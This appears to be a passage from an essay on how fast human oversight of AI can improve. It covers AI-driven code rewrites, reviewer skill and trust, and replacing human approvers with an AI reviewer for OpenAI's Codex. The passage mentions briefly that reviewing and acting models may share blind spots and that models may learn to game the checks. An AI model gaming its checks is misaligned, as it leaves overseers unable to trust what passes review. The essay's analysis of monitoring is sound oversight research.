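Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he discussed translation rules with Claude for three hours, tried them on three files, and then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once on all 1,448 files. Two more copies reviewed each piece of new code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. The agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude and owner of Bun, thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

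GitHub took about three and a half months to move the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the total at around $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of the lead engineer's time, compared with a year or two for a whole team. The lead engineer's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

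People could not have checked this much code by reading it closely. Sumner's final change added just over a million lines, or about 92,000 a day over the 11 days. Toub's teammates reviewed the GitHub code, but it came in 128 pull requests (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

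The engineers could work this way because they already had a standard to check against. Bun's test suite makes more than a million individual checks and is written in a language the rewrite did not affect. Danjou, who used AI to move a smaller program from Python to Rust, trusted the result because the old program defined correct behaviour. Danjou also split the work into changes of a few hundred lines so that people could review each one in a sitting. Generating the code alone would have taken a few days, but the whole job took three weeks.

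Even with such a standard, 19 known faults got past Bun's tests and AI reviewers, though Sumner's team has since fixed them. In one case, Rust left out an instruction that Zig would have kept, but only in the released version, so the fault did not appear in the version that developers use for debugging.

Overseers rarely have an old program to compare with, but some of what a review team needs is ordinary software, such as a screen that shows evidence before a verdict or a program that sorts cases by risk. Agents can probably build these in days. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which AI wrote every line, including the tests and monitoring tools, in an estimated tenth of the usual time. AI can also propose hundreds of faulty outputs overnight for use as test cases, but people have to confirm that the faults are real and resemble natural ones.

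Skill is harder to produce this way. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Imas reviews, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was widest on debugging, which is close to what a code reviewer does. But the support agents still worked faster during outages of their assistant than they had before they got it, so people can learn from an assistant in some jobs.

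Reviewers can reasonably trust an assistant only after seeing how often it is right, and that record takes time to build. Managers also have to give reviewers the authority to stop a system. An agent could draft the new rules for this in a minute, but people would still have to agree to them.

Some evidence suggests that spending on people matters more than spending on software. In a study of over 12,000 European firms that Imas also reviews, AI raised labour productivity by an average of 4 percent. Each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 points to the gain, and each extra point on software and data added 2.4. The larger gain from training may be because well-run firms train their staff more, and the surveys ended in 2024, before agents made software much cheaper.

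Slow human work limits how much software can speed up preparation. In the earlier example of a ten-person review team, preparation took 26 weeks. Suppose agents could do 16 of those weeks' work ten times as fast. Preparation would still take 11.6 weeks (10 + 16 ÷ 10), and it would take 10 weeks even if the agents did their share instantly.

### A new model behind the same screen

A review team can get a better assistant overnight if the developer replaces the model without changing the interface. A factory that wanted a motor on every machine had to buy the motors and often needed a new building. In METR's fixed research task, people with a newer model worked much faster than people with an older one, without having to reorganise anything first.

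But reviewers learn where an assistant is weak, and a new one may be weak elsewhere. Suppose a team's work contains 100 faults, 60 in calculations and 40 in access rights. The old assistant finds 54 of the calculation faults but 10 of the access faults. Reviewers know this, so they check access rights themselves and find 60 percent of the access faults the assistant missed. A new assistant finds 36 calculation faults and 38 access faults.

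| | Found by the assistant | Found by reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant, reviewers check access rights | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| New assistant, reviewers still check access rights | 74 | 1 | 75 |
| New assistant, reviewers check calculations | 74 | 14 | 88 |

The new assistant finds ten more faults than the old one, yet the team does worse until its reviewers change their habits.

Changing habits can take months. In the customer-support study, the most sceptical agents at first followed fewer than 20 percent of the assistant's suggestions, but they followed far more by the fifth month. The best agents also came to follow more of them, even though, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Familiarity seems to increase people's trust in an assistant whether or not its suggestions improve their work.

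An employer can speed up the adjustment by running each new model on the team's test cases and telling reviewers where it is weak. That works only if the cases cover the new weaknesses, so the team will often need to add more cases.

Faster preparation is valuable when models change often. When the ten-person team had to start again every 26 weeks, it averaged about 370 cases a week, fewer than the 420 it could have handled without any preparation. Suppose agents cut the preparation to 11.6 weeks. The team would still handle 370 cases a week during that time, but it would handle 540 a week for the remaining 14.4 weeks, raising its average to about 464. Whether the preparation is worth doing at all could therefore depend on having cheap software.

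### Replacing the checker

An employer can also avoid the delay by having an AI agent do the checking instead of people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for Codex, its coding agent. Previously, users could either approve Codex's frequent requests to act outside a restricted environment or give it full access and lose that oversight. In the new mode, a separate agent approves or denies the requests. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often, and the reviewing agent approves around 99 percent of the requests it reviews.

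The change increases oversight for a user who had given Codex full access, but may reduce it for one who had read every request carefully. Few people can read hundreds of similar requests carefully, so on balance the change may well stop more of the dangerous actions.

Suppose Codex makes 1,000 requests a week, of which 10 are dangerous, and a tired user stops 3 of them. A reviewing agent that stops 8 would be a large improvement, but the user is no better at recognising dangerous requests and now gets less practice. Oversight could therefore improve quickly even if people are slow to get better at it.

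An employer who can replace a checker with AI also has less reason to spend months training one, building test cases for one or redesigning the job. If many employers choose replacement over these complementary investments, human overseers could improve more slowly than the history of computers suggests.

People would make fewer decisions with an AI checker, but they would still have to decide whether the checker is good enough. That decision is harder than judging a single request and matters more, because a checker with one bad rule can let through every dangerous action of a certain kind. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are versions of the same model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that models may learn to game the checks.

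### Which delays get shorter

The table shows how each argument affects the three causes of delay in premise 2, as they apply to human overseers.

| | Complementary investment | Measurement error | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains within a month | Shorter if labelled cases already exist | No change | No change |
| Few adopters | No change | No change | Much shorter in laboratories |
| AI builds the tools | Shorter for software, little change for skill, trust and authority | Shorter for faults that people can plant | Slightly shorter |
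| Better models in the same interface | Longer if reviewers must relearn | Longer if old test results no longer apply | Shorter |
| AI replaces the checker | Employers may never invest | Someone must now measure the AI checker too | People use assistance less |

The delay from slow adoption shrinks most, at least in the laboratories, where it has fallen to months. Complementary investment took large firms years with computers. It might take a small team months, but the team may have to repeat part of it for each new model.

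Of the causes of the delay, measurement error shrinks least. AI agents can create several hundred planted faults in a day, and once people have confirmed them, an employer could compare reviewers with and without an AI assistant within weeks. But a naturally occurring fault that takes a year to surface will still take a year, however good the assistant is. A laboratory's reviewers could therefore improve long before it has good evidence of the improvement.
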